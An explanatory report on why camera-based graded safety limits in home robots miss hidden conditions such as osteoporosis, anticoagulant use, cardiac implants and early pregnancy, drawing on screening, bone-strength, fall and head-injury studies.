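# Hidden vulnerabilities that machine perception cannot detect

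## What it means to grade protection by visible signs

Graded protection is a rule under which a machine applies stricter limits to people it classifies as more easily injured. Some cars already have a version of it, in seat belts that adjust their restraining force to the occupant. Designers of home and care robots have reason to want one too, since their robots would work within arm's reach of toddlers, athletes and ninety-year-olds. But much of what makes a body easy to injure is not visible. A hidden condition is a state of health that raises the risk of injury and that nobody can reliably recognise by looking at the person. Examples include osteoporosis (a loss of bone density that makes bones break more easily), early pregnancy, epilepsy, treatment with anticoagulants (drugs that slow blood clotting) and a cardiac implant (a pacemaker or an implanted defibrillator).

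Suppose a home robot carries laundry, hands people things and steadies them as they get out of a chair. Its makers have set it to move more slowly and press more lightly when the person beside it looks old or frail. A 55-year-old woman with osteoporosis who stands straight, walks briskly and weighs 67 kilograms looks neither, so the robot moves as fast and presses as hard with her as it would with any healthy adult.

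This robot is imaginary, but the market is moving towards it. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts shipments of humanoid robots at about 2,500 in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026, though most robots at work are still single-purpose factory machines. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 1X is taking pre-orders for a $20,000 home humanoid and says US deliveries start in 2026.

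### Why anyone would grade

A robot maker could skip this grading and treat everybody as fragile, but the robot would have to move more slowly. A contact limit is the greatest force or pressure a robot may apply to a given part of the body, and the robot's permitted speed is proportional to it, other things being equal. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, calculated how worst-case assumptions affect the speed of one widely used robot arm. If the controller knows that the arm could only strike someone's abdomen, and that the person is free to recoil, the average permitted speed is about 1.7 metres per second. For the face it is 0.22. A robot that cannot tell which part of the body is in its way has to assume the face, and so can move at only about an eighth of the speed allowed for the abdomen. If the controller also uses the cruder estimate of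 the arm's mass that the industrial specification proposes, and assumes that the person could be trapped against something, the permitted speed falls to 0.10 metres per second, or 6% of the speed allowed for the abdomen.

Those figures are graded by body part, and nobody has to guess at anyone's health to use them. They don't show how much would be lost by treating every adult as if she had osteoporosis, which could be much less. But they show why a designer looks for a way to relax the worst-case assumption.

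Besides slowing a robot down, separation rules and speed limits that are applied too conservatively can rule out useful physical contact altogether, as Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*. A robot that backs away whenever someone comes close cannot steady a person getting out of a chair. They also hold that acceptable limits depend on the user, and give the example of a premature infant, whose head and airway call for evidence specific to that vulnerability. So there is a respectable case for grading protection, since people differ in what they can withstand, but it assumes that the machine can tell who is more vulnerable.

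### The four steps, and where the scheme fails

Any graded scheme has to sense, classify, choose a limit and act. In the robot's case, cameras and other instruments record the woman's outline, posture and walk. Software turns those measurements into a class, such as "frail" or "robust". A table or formula assigns each class a contact limit and a maximum speed, and the controller keeps the motors within those limits.

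No camera records bone density, so the software has to use a proxy, a visible feature such as apparent age or gait. The woman therefore loses her protection even though nothing malfunctions. The camera accurately records her upright posture, the software correctly finds that she looks healthy, the table returns the limit for healthy adults, and the controller holds to that limit exactly.

Machine sensing can be very accurate. In *Assessing Physical Frailty and Fall-Risk Indicators with Social Robots* (2026), robots led 81 older adults through standard frailty and fall-risk tests in a rehabilitation centre's research lab. Agreement was excellent for most completion times and gait measures, with an intraclass correlation above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. A guided test in a clinic is much easier to measure than someone crossing a kitchen. But even if the home robot were just as accurate, it would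 correctly find nothing wrong with the 55-year-old's walk.

Some evidence from working robots suggests that interpretation is the weak point. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, warn that success at one step between a request and its physical result does not mean success at the next. They cite 30 trials of a four-legged robot running CORE, a system that infers safety rules from camera images and then enforces them. The remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or putting a boundary in the wrong place, rather than from failing to enforce a correct boundary. Better software might correct some misreadings like these when a camera can see the hazard. It would not help the woman much, because camera images do not show that her bones are weaker than a neighbour's.

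How much the error harms her depends on how the scheme sets its limits. The default limit is the one the robot applies when it has no information about a person's health. If the scheme gives people who look robust a looser limit than the default, her good posture leaves her worse protected than if the robot had no camera. Under a protective-only adjustment, perception may make the default limit stricter but never looser. She would then get the default limit, which may or may not be gentle enough for her bones.

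### Counting the people a rule misses

A designer cannot tell from one woman's case how many people are like her, and needs three measures to find out. Prevalence is the share of a population that has a condition at a given time. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a rule correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the rule correctly leaves out.

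Medicine supplies a rule very close to what a robot might use. The Osteoporosis Self-Assessment Tool, which doctors use to decide whom to send for a bone scan, needs only age and weight, two things a camera could estimate. It subtracts the person's age in years from her weight in kilograms, multiplies by 0.2 and drops the decimals. A score below 2 flags her. Zheng, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Younger Postmenopausal Women With Osteoporosis Using USPSTF-Recommended Osteoporosis Risk Assessment Tools*, checked the rule against scans of the hip and spine in 6,067 healthy postmenopausal women aged 50 to 64. Scaled to 1,000 women, their result looks like this:

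| | Has osteoporosis | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule flags her | 87 | 266 | 353 |
| Rule leaves her out | 54 | 593 | 647 |
| Total | 141 | 859 | 1,000 |

The prevalence of osteoporosis is 14.1%. In the full sample, the rule had a sensitivity of 62.4% and a specificity of 68.5%. Three out of four women whom the rule flags do not have osteoporosis, and about one in twelve of the women it does not flag has it.

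The woman in the kitchen is one of the 54. Her score is 0.2 × (67 − 55), or 2.4, which rounds down to 2, just too high for the rule to flag her. At age 55, the rule flags only women who weigh less than 65 kilograms. She weighs 67 kilograms, which was the average for the women with osteoporosis in the study.

The rule makes these errors even though clinic staff weighed the women by a standard protocol and the researchers had their ages. A robot guessing both from an image would presumably do worse. A more cautious cutoff does not solve the problem. Flagging every score below 4 raises sensitivity to 84.2%, but specificity falls to 43.2%, so the rule flags more than half of the women without the disease. Flagging every score below 13 catches 99.1% of cases but correctly leaves out only 2% of the other women. At that cutoff, the robot would treat nearly every woman in this age group as frail,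 so the designer is back to setting one strict limit for all of them.

### Four ways a condition can stay hidden

Conditions escape notice for different reasons, and a remedy that works for one reason can be useless for another.

Some vulnerabilities have no outward sign. Alshahrani, Alsulaiman and colleagues (2023) note in *Use of the Osteoporosis Self-Assessment Tool as a Screening Tool for Osteoporosis* that osteoporosis is commonly called a "silent disease" because bone loss is gradual and causes no symptoms. Anticoagulants don't change a person's posture or walk.

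A visible sign can appear too late to prevent injury. People associate osteoporosis with a rounded upper back, which doctors call hyperkyphosis when the curve is excessive. In *The Clinical Relevance of Hyperkyphosis*, Koelé, Lems and Willems (2020) propose a threshold of 50 degrees. They report an average curve of 35 to 38 degrees in adults aged 65 and over, and an increase of 3.8 degrees with each spinal fracture. If fractures were the only cause, an average back would need about four of them to reach the threshold. A robot that softens its grip when it sees a stoop would therefore be responding to fractures that it should have helped prevent.

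Healthy people can have the same stoop. According to Koelé and colleagues, 20 to 40% of older adults have hyperkyphosis by the usual thresholds, but only 40% of people with hyperkyphosis have spinal fractures. People can also stoop because their discs dry out and their back muscles weaken with age, and the tendency partly runs in families. Some of the other 60% may have osteoporosis that has not yet broken a bone, so not all of them would be false alarms. The sign also misses some people with fractures. In *Associations between vertebral fractures, increased thoracic kyphosis, a flexed posture and falls*, a study of 51 older patients, 13 of the 20 with spinal fractures had a marked stoop and 7 did not. Of the 31 without fractures, 15 had a marked stoop. With so few patients, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

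Last, the person may not know about the condition either. The natural remedy for an invisible condition is for the person to disclose it by word, badge, card or device. Disclosure can make up for a missing, late or ambiguous sign, but only if someone has diagnosed the condition. US guidelines, as Zheng and colleagues describe them, recommend routine bone scans for women from 65. For younger postmenopausal women, they recommend first using a risk tool to choose whom to scan, and the age-and-weight rule is one of the tools they name. At 55 and 67 kilograms, the woman scores too high for the rule to select her. The same calculation that keeps her out of the robot's "frail" class may therefore also keep her from getting a diagnosis, and if the robot asked whether she had osteoporosis, she could honestly say no.

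Even broken bones can go unnoticed. *Associations of self-reported height loss and kyphosis with vertebral fractures*, a survey of Japanese women aged 60 and over, found that women who reported a stoop or a loss of height were more likely to have spinal fractures on X-ray. It proposes using such self-reports to find fractures that doctors have missed. Asking about height loss might therefore reveal more than asking about osteoporosis, at least among women old enough to have started losing height.

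### Vulnerable to what?

So far the hazard has been a knock or a squeeze. Change the hazard and a different set of people is at risk.

Suppose a man with an implanted defibrillator lives in the same house. Medtronic's *What will happen if someone with a heart device is hit*, a device maker's page for patients, advises that a bump on the implant site should generally have no effect on the device, though people should avoid rough contact that could damage it or its leads. But magnets can affect many implants, which have a "magnet mode" that doctors switch on with a strong magnet during certain procedures. FDA's *Magnets in Cell Phones and Smart Watches May Affect Pacemakers*, a notice from the US regulator of medical devices, warns that magnets in consumer electronics can trigger this mode by accident. A defibrillator may then fail to detect a dangerously fast heartbeat until the magnet moves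 away. The regulator advises keeping these electronics six inches (15 centimetres) from the implant, but believes the risk to patients is low and knew of no adverse events when it wrote the notice.

Robots contain magnets too. Omron, which makes mobile robots for industry, tells people with medical implants to stay 30 centimetres away from the underside of one platform. Certain maintenance procedures expose that underside. Contact limits don't cover this hazard, because the robot can cause harm without touching anyone.

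The robot could give each person a single vulnerability score and slow down for those who score high. If it somehow learned about both conditions, it might give the woman and the man the same high score. Slowing its arm would help her, but it wouldn't protect him from a magnet in the gripper, and might keep the magnet near his chest for longer. Giving him a low score because he can withstand a bump wouldn't protect him from the magnet either.

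Even within one disease, a proxy's accuracy can depend on which bones are being assessed. Zheng and colleagues found that the age-and-weight rule identified low bone density fairly well at the femoral neck, the narrow part of the thigh bone near the hip, with an AUC of 0.82. (The AUC is the chance that a rule ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) For low density at any of the hip and spine sites, the AUC was 0.72. A designer would therefore have to know which bones the robot is likely to load before deciding how far to rely on the rule.

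Pagliarani and colleagues ask anyone making a safety claim to specify the intended users, the task, the environment and the permitted kinds of contact. For graded protection, that means defining the classes by pairs of one condition and one hazard, each with its own limit. The woman needs a limit on force, while the man needs a minimum distance from the magnet even if the arm moves gently.

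## Osteoporosis and anticoagulants in knocks and falls

Suppose the robot bumps the 55-year-old woman with osteoporosis as hard as it bumps an 80-year-old neighbour who takes apixaban, a common anticoagulant. Both may be injured more seriously than other people would be, because her bones are weak and his blood clots slowly. For both, the bump itself may matter less than whether it makes them fall.

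### How bone loses its strength

The body constantly replaces old bone, but from middle age it tends to build slightly less than it breaks down. The dense outer shell of each bone gets thinner, and the spongy interior, a lattice of fine struts, loses some struts while others become thinner. A thinner shell cracks under a smaller load, and the struts left in a sparser lattice buckle more easily. The bone material also becomes more brittle. Between ages 35 and 70, shell bone loses about 15 to 20% of its bending strength, and spongy bone loses about half its compressive strength.

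Bone loses strength faster than it loses density. As a rule of thumb, the strength of spongy bone varies with roughly the square of its density, so bone that has lost 30% of its density keeps only about half its strength (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Keaveny, Kopperdahl and colleagues (2009), in *Age-Dependence of Femoral Strength in White Women and Men*, estimated the effect for the whole hip. They took CT scans of 679 residents of Rochester, Minnesota, turned each scan into a computer model of the upper thigh bone, and simulated a sideways fall onto the hip, increasing the load until the model broke. At about age 85, bone density at the narrow neck of the thigh bone was 26% lower than at about age 30 in women and 21% lower in men, while the breaking load was 55% lower in women and 39% lower in men. The decline began in the mid-40s for women and about ten years later for men.

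Those figures compare people of different ages rather than following the same people over time, and nearly all the participants were white. The breaking loads were calculated rather than measured, though the method had agreed well with laboratory tests on 76 cadavers.

### Diagnosis, and how often it never happens

Doctors diagnose osteoporosis with an X-ray scan that measures bone density, usually at the hip and lower spine. They convert the result into a T-score, which compares it with the average for healthy young women:

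T = (patient's density − young average) ÷ standard deviation among the young

A T-score of −2.5 or below means osteoporosis, and one between −1 and −2.5 means low bone mass, a milder loss that often comes first. For one make of scanner, the average for young adults at the neck of the thigh bone is 0.98 grams per square centimetre, with a standard deviation of 0.12. A woman who measures 0.70 has a T-score of (0.70 − 0.98) ÷ 0.12, or −2.3, so she doesn't have osteoporosis at that site.

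The result depends on the young comparison group. When Keaveny and colleagues used young women from Rochester instead of the manufacturer's figures, the average was 1.00 and the standard deviation 0.09, so the same woman would score −3.3. This change alone raised the share of women aged 50 and over classified as having osteoporosis at this site from 7.2% to 24.3%.

CDC's *Osteoporosis or Low Bone Mass in Older Adults*, a report from the US public health agency, gives national figures for 2017–2018 from scans of the hip and spine:

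| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Osteoporosis, age 50–64 | 13.1% | 3.3% |
| Osteoporosis, age 65 and over | 27.1% | 5.7% |
| Low bone mass, age 50–64 | 50.3% | 27.5% |
| Low bone mass, age 65 and over | 52.9% | 40.7% |

Across the two categories, 80% of women aged 65 and over have bone density below the normal range. The survey left out people in nursing homes and other institutions, so makers of care-home robots can't assume that these figures apply to their users.

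Most people with osteoporosis don't know they have it. In the same national survey, 69% of people aged 50 and over whose scans showed the disease said nobody had ever told them they had osteoporosis or brittle bones. The share was 87% among men and 64% among women. Among age groups, it was highest for people in their fifties, at 85%, though that figure rests on only 84 people with the disease. These percentages use a different measurement of the thigh bone from CDC's, which finds osteoporosis in 24% of people aged 50 and over, about twice CDC's figure. Some of the people counted as undiagnosed might therefore have passed an ordinary clinic scan.

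The fractures osteoporosis causes can also go undiagnosed. Schröder and Falk (2025), in *Silent Vertebral Fractures in Elderly Patients*, X-rayed the spines of 106 patients, average age 79, who were in a German hospital for surgery on some other broken bone. Sixty of them (57%) had spinal fractures that nobody had known about, and one woman had seven. Only 14 of those 60 had an osteoporosis diagnosis.

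Even when a doctor sees an osteoporotic fracture, the osteoporosis often goes undiagnosed. *Bone evaluation study-2* (Hadji, Esterberg and colleagues, 2024) found 10,709 people in German insurance records who had an osteoporotic fracture in 2018. Only 39% had a diagnosis of osteoporosis. By its counts, the share was 44% for women and 21% for men.

Even if everyone with osteoporosis were diagnosed and a robot knew every diagnosis, it would miss many people whose bones break easily. Keaveny and colleagues note that most osteoporotic fractures happen to people whose scans don't show osteoporosis. In an earlier study of older men, every man with a calculated hip strength below 2,900 newtons had broken a hip during follow-up, so they set a danger threshold of 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Of the 74 women in their fifties, 22% fell below that threshold, yet none had osteoporosis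 at the neck of the thigh bone by the manufacturer's standard. A threshold based on older men may not suit younger women, who probably fall less often.

### What it takes to break a hip, a rib or a wrist

The best direct comparison of old and young bone is for the hip. Courtney (1995), in *Age-related reductions in the strength of the femur*, reports tests on a small sample of 17 thigh bones, eight from older donors (average age 74) and nine from younger ones (average age 33). The researchers loaded each bone as a sideways fall would. The older bones broke at half the load and absorbed a third of the energy. Density at the neck of the bone accounted for 92% of the variation in breaking load, which is why doctors can use a density scan to judge strength.

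*Could martial arts fall training be safe for persons with osteoporosis* uses an average breaking load of 3,100 newtons for older women's thigh bones, about the weight of 315 kilograms. The standard deviation is 1,200 newtons, so some bones are much weaker than average. The paper subtracts two standard deviations to get 700 newtons, a load that should be safe for 97.7% of older women. A push of 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram bag, is a seventh of that. If the robot nudged an older woman's hip that gently, the nudge itself would be very unlikely to break it.

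A robot that helps someone up may squeeze their ribs, which are thin. In *Experimental study exploring the factors that promote rib fragility in the elderly*, Liebsch, Hübner and colleagues (2021) compressed 89 ribs from 13 donors, aged 55 to 99, from front to back until they broke. Older ribs and ribs from donors with low bone density tended to break at lower loads. The thickness of the rib's outer shell predicted the breaking load better than density or age did, with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.49 for density and −0.45 for age. Density accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in breaking load. The donors' sex made no clear difference.

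Those tests included no young donors, so they can't show how much strength a rib loses over adult life. The computer simulations in *Explaining and predicting the increased thorax injury in aged females* compared young and old ribs, and the old ones broke at a lower force, partly because of their changed shape and partly because of their weaker material. A robot's grip on a living chest also differs from the laboratory set-up, because muscle, cartilage and neighbouring ribs share the load.

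The wrist is the main concern for someone aged 55. *Smaller Radius Width in Women With Distal Radius Fractures* notes that wrist fractures become more common in women in their early to mid 50s, and are typically the first fractures osteoporosis causes, before those of the spine and hip. They usually happen when someone falls forward onto an outstretched hand.

Evidence on the load that breaks a wrist is less complete than evidence on the hip. In tests from November 2026, described in *A feasible and cost-effective method to induce distal radius fractures*, Krüger, Terndrup and colleagues (2026) dropped a 13.8-kilogram weight from 89 centimetres onto 15 forearms from cadavers, an impact of 120 joules. Eleven wrists broke at the first blow and the other four at the second. The researchers did not know the donors' ages or the force that reached the bone, so their results can't be used to compare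 old wrists with young ones.

*Vascular Health and Cutaneous Sensation are Predictive of Upper Limb Bone Loss*, a study of stroke survivors, estimated wrist strength from scans. The breaking load was 990 newtons lower in the arm weakened by the stroke than in the other, a difference of about 25%. That implies roughly 3,000 newtons for the weakened arm and 4,000 for the other, so the safe force for a robot's grip may depend on which arm it holds. The study also cites earlier research in which the five-year risk of a forearm fracture roughly doubled with each 811-newton drop in wrist strength.

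### Why the fall matters more than the push

The woman's fall would release about 90 times as much energy as a slow robot arm carries. If her centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, her 67 kilograms release 67 × 9.8 × 0.7, or about 460 joules. A robot arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms, travelling at 1 metre per second, carries ½ × 10 × 1², or 5 joules. Muscles, padding and the floor absorb a lot of the fall's energy, but if even a quarter reached one wrist, that would be close to the impact that broke most of the wrists in Krüger and colleagues' tests.

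Researchers cannot measure the force of a dangerous fall directly because testing volunteers would be unethical, so they use cadavers, dummies or simulations (Fleps, Vuille and colleagues, 2018, *A novel sideways fall simulator to study hip fractures ex vivo*). *Impact forces in backward falls*, which reconstructed falls from video, puts the average peak force on the pelvis at 3,510 newtons, with a wide spread of 2,215 either way. The force was lower when the person landed partly on a hand. Because these were backward falls, the figure is not directly comparable with the strength of a hip in a sideways fall.

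Courtney compares estimates from earlier research of the force on the hip in a sideways fall with the strength of the tested bones. On average, the force of a fall from standing was about 50% more than the older bones could bear, and about 20% less than the younger bones could. On those figures, the same fall would break a typical 74-year-old's hip but not a typical 33-year-old's.

Fewer than 5% of older people's falls break a hip, although these estimates imply that most would. The estimates assume a direct landing on the hip, but people often land elsewhere, put out a hand or twist as they go down. *Impact direction from a fall influences the failure load* tested 33 thigh bones from cadavers at three angles and found that the angle of impact affects the breaking load as much as age-related bone loss does. Posture also changes the force. In the simulations in *Upright trunk and lateral or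 slight anterior rotation of the pelvis* (Kleiven and Sahandifar, 2022), sideways falls loaded the thigh bone most when the trunk was upright and the person landed squarely on the side of the hip or rolled slightly forward.

The robot can influence some of this. *Hip Fractures*, a review of the biomechanics, explains that the way a person first loses balance determines whether they fall forwards, sideways or backwards, and that leg strength affects whether they can recover. A shove from the side may therefore be worse for the hip than an equally hard one from behind, which may instead put the wrists at risk. *Variations in situational risk factors for fractures* links wrist fractures in older women to forward and sideways falls.

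A contact limit does not cover any of this, because a force that is harmless to someone sitting down may topple the same person standing on one leg. A robot can also cause a fall without applying any force, by letting go of someone halfway out of a chair. None of these tests measured how hard a push has to be to make a frail person fall, which a designer would need to know to turn the results into a safety limit.

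### What anticoagulants do to a bleed

When a blood vessel tears, small cell fragments called platelets plug the hole. A chain of proteins in the blood then produces thrombin, which builds a mesh of fibres that holds the plug in place. Anticoagulants interrupt that chain. Warfarin, the oldest in common use, blocks the vitamin K that the liver needs to make several of the proteins. Dabigatran blocks thrombin, while apixaban, rivaroxaban and edoxaban block factor Xa, the protein that produces thrombin. Antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin and clopidogrel, are a separate group that makes it harder for the plug to form.

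A vessel torn in a knock or fall bleeds for longer in someone taking anticoagulants. On the shin, this usually causes a larger bruise. The skull has little room for extra blood, so bleeding there can put pressure on the brain. In older people, the blood usually collects just under the brain's tough outer covering, where a blow can tear small veins. Slow bleeding there may cause no symptoms at first.

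Most people who take these drugs do so because of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart. In hospital data from *Incidence and risk factors for delayed intracranial hemorrhage after mild brain injury* (Capsoni, Carpani and colleagues, 2025), among patients with a recorded reason, atrial fibrillation accounted for 90% of those on the newer drugs and 75% of those on warfarin or a related drug. Neither the irregular heartbeat nor the drug shows in someone's posture or walk.

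Anticoagulant use appears to rise steeply with age. In southern Sweden, at least 13% of adult emergency visits for head injury in 2017 and 2018 involved someone on anticoagulants (André, Björkelund and colleagues, 2024, *The prevalence of clinically relevant delayed intracranial hemorrhage in head trauma patients*). Among head-injury patients who had a scan at a Norwegian hospital, whose median age was 74, the share was 29% (Bahr, Visnes and Brommeland, 2026, *No delayed intracranial hemorrhage in head injury patients on oral anticoagulants*). Among patients with an average age of 85 at five hospitals in France, Monaco and Slovakia, it was 45%.

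These are shares of injured people and probably overstate anticoagulant use in the general population, because hospitals are more likely to see and scan someone who takes the drugs. To estimate how many users of a home robot take anticoagulants, its maker would need prescription records for people of similar ages to those users.

### Do people on anticoagulants bleed more often?

The patients with an average age of 85 come from *Risk stratification for significant acute traumatic intracranial hemorrhage in older adults* (Dubucs, Even and colleagues, 2026). From July 2023 to June 2025, the researchers enrolled 1,620 people aged 65 and over who had hit their heads in a fall from standing, a chair or a bed. All were awake, or nearly so, when they reached hospital, and all had a head CT scan. Doctors recorded each patient's medicines, symptoms and injuries before ordering the scan, so the result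 couldn't influence their notes.

The scans showed a significant bleed inside the skull in 72 patients, or 4.4%. Five needed brain surgery, and ten died of the head injury. Patients on anticoagulants didn't bleed more often. In the study, 29 of the 731 patients who took them had a significant bleed (4.0%), compared with 43 of the other 889 (4.8%).

That is surprising, because if the drugs give a torn vessel more time to bleed, some leaks that would have sealed unnoticed should grow large enough to show on a scan. But 72 bleeds are too few to rule out a modest effect. A standard calculation on those counts gives a 95% range for the odds of a bleed on anticoagulants, from half the odds of the other patients to about a third higher. The comparison group probably also included many people on antiplatelet drugs, which have their own bleeding risks.

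*Head injury in older adults presenting to the ambulance service* (Barrett, Williams and colleagues, 2023) covers 3,545 people aged 60 and over whom an English ambulance service saw for a head injury in 2020. Crews took 2,111 of them to hospital, where scans found bleeds in 162. Among those taken to hospital, the odds of a bleed were 63% lower for people on warfarin than for people not on it, and 38% lower for people on the newer anticoagulants. For people on clopidogrel, the odds were about twice as high, even after adjustment for other factors.

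Anticoagulants almost certainly don't protect the brain from bleeding. A likelier explanation is that the two groups reached hospital by different routes. UK ambulance guidelines tell crews to take in anyone on anticoagulants who has hit their head, even without symptoms. Other people are more likely to go only if something seems wrong. The invented figures below show how that could make a harmful drug look protective:

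| | On anticoagulants | Not on them |
|---|---|---|
| People who hit their heads | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who have a bleed | 20 | 10 |
| People taken to hospital | 1,000 | 200 |
| Bleeds among those taken in | 20 | 8 |
| Bleed rate in hospital | 2% | 4% |

Here the drug doubles the true risk but appears to halve it in the hospital's records. Barrett and colleagues' data fit this explanation, since people on anticoagulants were much more likely to go to hospital. But the data can't show how much of the difference this accounts for, because nobody scanned the people who stayed at home.

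The same problem could affect the results of Dubucs and colleagues, who included only people who had a scan. It is probably smaller there, because in their earlier work doctors scanned about three-quarters of such patients. Neither study shows or rules out that anticoagulants make a bleed more likely after a fall.

Dubucs and colleagues had doctors rate each patient's frailty, and found significant bleeds in 3.1% of the robust patients, 5.2% of the frail and 2.2% of the severely frail. These differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that a robot could identify people at risk of a bleed by how frail they look. A robot might also miss a bleed after it has happened. In 11 of the 72 patients with a significant bleed, doctors could see no mark on the head. In the ambulance study, 62 of the 162 people with a bleed had neither symptoms of a head injury nor an abnormal level of consciousness.

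### Bleeds that appear later and bleeds that grow

Recent evidence suggests that people on anticoagulants rarely start bleeding after going home with a normal head scan, a risk that has long worried doctors. André and colleagues studied 2,362 Swedish emergency visits by people on anticoagulants who had injured their heads. Scans found 256 bleeds within 30 days, nearly all on the first scan. In 21 cases a later scan found a bleed after a clear first scan, but 16 of those patients had hit their heads again in the meantime. That left five delayed bleeds, or 0.2% of visits. Two of the five patients died, one of them from an infection after surgery on a broken leg.

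André and colleagues didn't rescan everyone, so they may have missed small bleeds that caused no trouble. Capsoni and colleagues studied 1,596 patients on anticoagulants, all of whom had a second scan 12 to 24 hours after a normal first one. They found 33 delayed bleeds, or about 2%. None needed surgery, and no patient died of bleeding within 30 days. At the Norwegian hospital, which had begun sending most such patients straight home, Bahr and colleagues found no delayed bleeds among 215 people with normal first scans. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as 1.7%.

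In the Swedish data, a second blow to the head accounted for about three times as many late bleeds as the original injury. A home robot may do more good by preventing the next fall than by watching for a delayed bleed.

All three studies covered people whose first scan was normal, so they can't show what anticoagulants do to a bleed that has already started. Judging by how the drugs work, that is where they should do the most harm. Bahr and colleagues note that bruises on the brain can grow within hours of an injury, especially in people on anticoagulants. To measure how much worse the drugs make the outcome, researchers would have to compare people with similar bleeds who were and weren't taking them. Dubucs and colleagues recorded ten deaths among their 72 patients with bleeds, but they didn't split the deaths by drug, and ten would be too few to settle the question anyway. The evidence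 here that anticoagulants make a bleed more severe therefore comes from the drugs' mechanism and clinical observation, and there is no reliable figure for the size of the effect.

Doctors can partly reverse the effects of anticoagulants, for instance with vitamin K for someone on warfarin, or with an infusion of concentrated clotting proteins. Eight of the 33 patients with delayed bleeds in Capsoni and colleagues' study received such treatment. So it helps if the ambulance crew knows about the drug, even when knowing earlier would not have prevented the fall.

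### What each condition adds to the same push

A rough formula separates the two ways in which a push can cause serious injury:

risk = chance of direct injury + (chance of a fall × chance that the fall injures)

Osteoporosis raises the chance that contact injures the woman directly and the chance that a fall injures her. The direct risk from a light push is probably very small at the hip. It is harder to judge at the ribs, where a squeeze could matter more. The largest increase is in the chance that a fall breaks a bone. Based on the forearm research, each 811-newton drop in the strength of her wrist would roughly double her risk of breaking it over five years. At the hip, old bone is about half as strong as young bone, but that figure compares people 40 years apart in age, so we can't use it to work out how much weaker her hip is than that of a healthy woman of 55.

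Anticoagulants add little to the direct harm from a push unless it lands on the head, though the neighbour may get a larger bruise. If he falls and hits his head, hospital evidence doesn't show that the drug makes a bleed more likely. It probably makes a bleed that does start more dangerous, by an unknown amount. Taking the drug can also expose him to harm when nothing bleeds. If a robot arm knocks his head in England, the ambulance guidelines call for him to go to hospital, where a long stay puts a frail person at risk of confusion and further falls.

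The chance of a fall is the largest gap in the evidence, and it multiplies the harm from both conditions. Suppose a nudge makes an older person fall once in 1,000 times, and one fall in 50 breaks a hip. A million nudges would lead to 20 broken hips, even though no single nudge was nearly strong enough to break a bone. If the robot halved the chance of a fall, for example by waiting until people have both feet on the floor, it would halve those fractures and should prevent about half of the head injuries from such falls. It could do that without knowing anything about the woman's bones or her neighbour's medicines.

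## Early pregnancy, pacemakers and exposures that are safe for most people

Preventing falls would protect the woman with osteoporosis and her neighbour, but some hazards don't involve a fall or a push. A healthy adult can stand beside a strong magnet or sit in a very hot bath without lasting harm, but the magnet can switch off part of a cardiac implant, and the bath may harm an embryo. Suppose the man with the implanted defibrillator has a visitor, a healthy 29-year-old who is five weeks pregnant and doesn't know it. Camera images would show nothing unusual about either of them.

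### When women learn that they are pregnant

Doctors count the weeks of pregnancy from the first day of the last period, about two weeks before conception. The visitor is five weeks pregnant, so she conceived about three weeks ago and her period is about a week late.

Branum and Ahrens's *Trends in Timing of Pregnancy Awareness Among US Women* uses national survey data to examine when women learned of 17,406 pregnancies that began between 1990 and 2012. On average, women learned at 5.5 weeks, but in 23% of the pregnancies they learned at seven weeks or later. Late discovery was more common among teenagers and in unintended pregnancies. The average showed no steady trend over the period.

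The survey didn't ask this question about pregnancies that ended in abortion, so it probably understates how often women find out late. The Guttmacher Institute, a US research organisation, surveyed more than 6,500 abortion patients in 2021 and 2022. Of these, 37% had learned they were pregnant at six weeks or later. The two surveys use different cut-offs, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

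Women in a Belgian study from 2022 to 2024 learned they were pregnant earlier, at a median of four weeks. Even so, *Alcohol, Tobacco and Illicit Drug Use During Pregnancy* found that about a third of those who reported drinking no alcohol while pregnant had stopped only once they knew, so their sincere answers left out the first weeks of pregnancy.

More sensitive home tests are unlikely to help women learn they are pregnant much sooner. Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) describes a study of 6,569 North American women who were trying to conceive, and were therefore watching for signs. Those who detected a pregnancy more than four days before their period was due found out only one to four days earlier than other women. Someone who isn't trying to conceive may have no reason to test until she misses a period, and *Capturing pregnancy recognition trajectories* points out that irregular cycles or continued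 bleeding can hide a missed period.

Medical records lag further behind. *GPs' awareness of pregnancy* found that family doctors had recorded a confirmation for 48% of 140,976 pregnancies between 2004 and 2020, and that 78% of those confirmations came in the first trimester. A robot with full access to the records would have found a first-trimester confirmation for only about 37% of the pregnancies. Recording improved over the period. Skin-temperature readings in *Feasibility of continuous distal body temperature for passive, early pregnancy detection* suggest that wearable sensors might eventually detect some pregnancies sooner.

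### Knocks and falls in the first trimester

During the first trimester, roughly the first 13 weeks, the uterus is small enough to sit inside the pelvis, whose bones shield it from most blows. According to *Management of Severe Traumatic Brain Injury in Pregnancy*, direct trauma rarely ends a pregnancy at this stage. A more likely cause of pregnancy loss is an injury so serious that the mother's blood pressure collapses and the uterus gets too little blood.

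It is difficult to test whether bumps cause miscarriages because miscarriage is common anyway. It ends roughly 10 to 15% of recognised pregnancies, mostly in the first trimester. If 12% of pregnant women miscarried at an even rate between weeks 5 and 13, about 1.5% would do so in any given week, including the week after a harmless bump. Researchers therefore have to compare the rates of early loss in injured and uninjured women.

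In the largest relevant study, *Socio-demographic characteristics of women sustaining injuries during pregnancy*, Virk, Hsu and Olsen followed 90,452 pregnant women in Denmark, 3,561 of whom had hospital treatment for an injury. The study recorded few early losses. Injured women had an 18% higher risk of miscarriage, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1% lower to 40% higher. Their risk of stillbirth was 67% higher (95% confidence interval 1% to 177% higher), based on only 17 stillbirths among the injured women.

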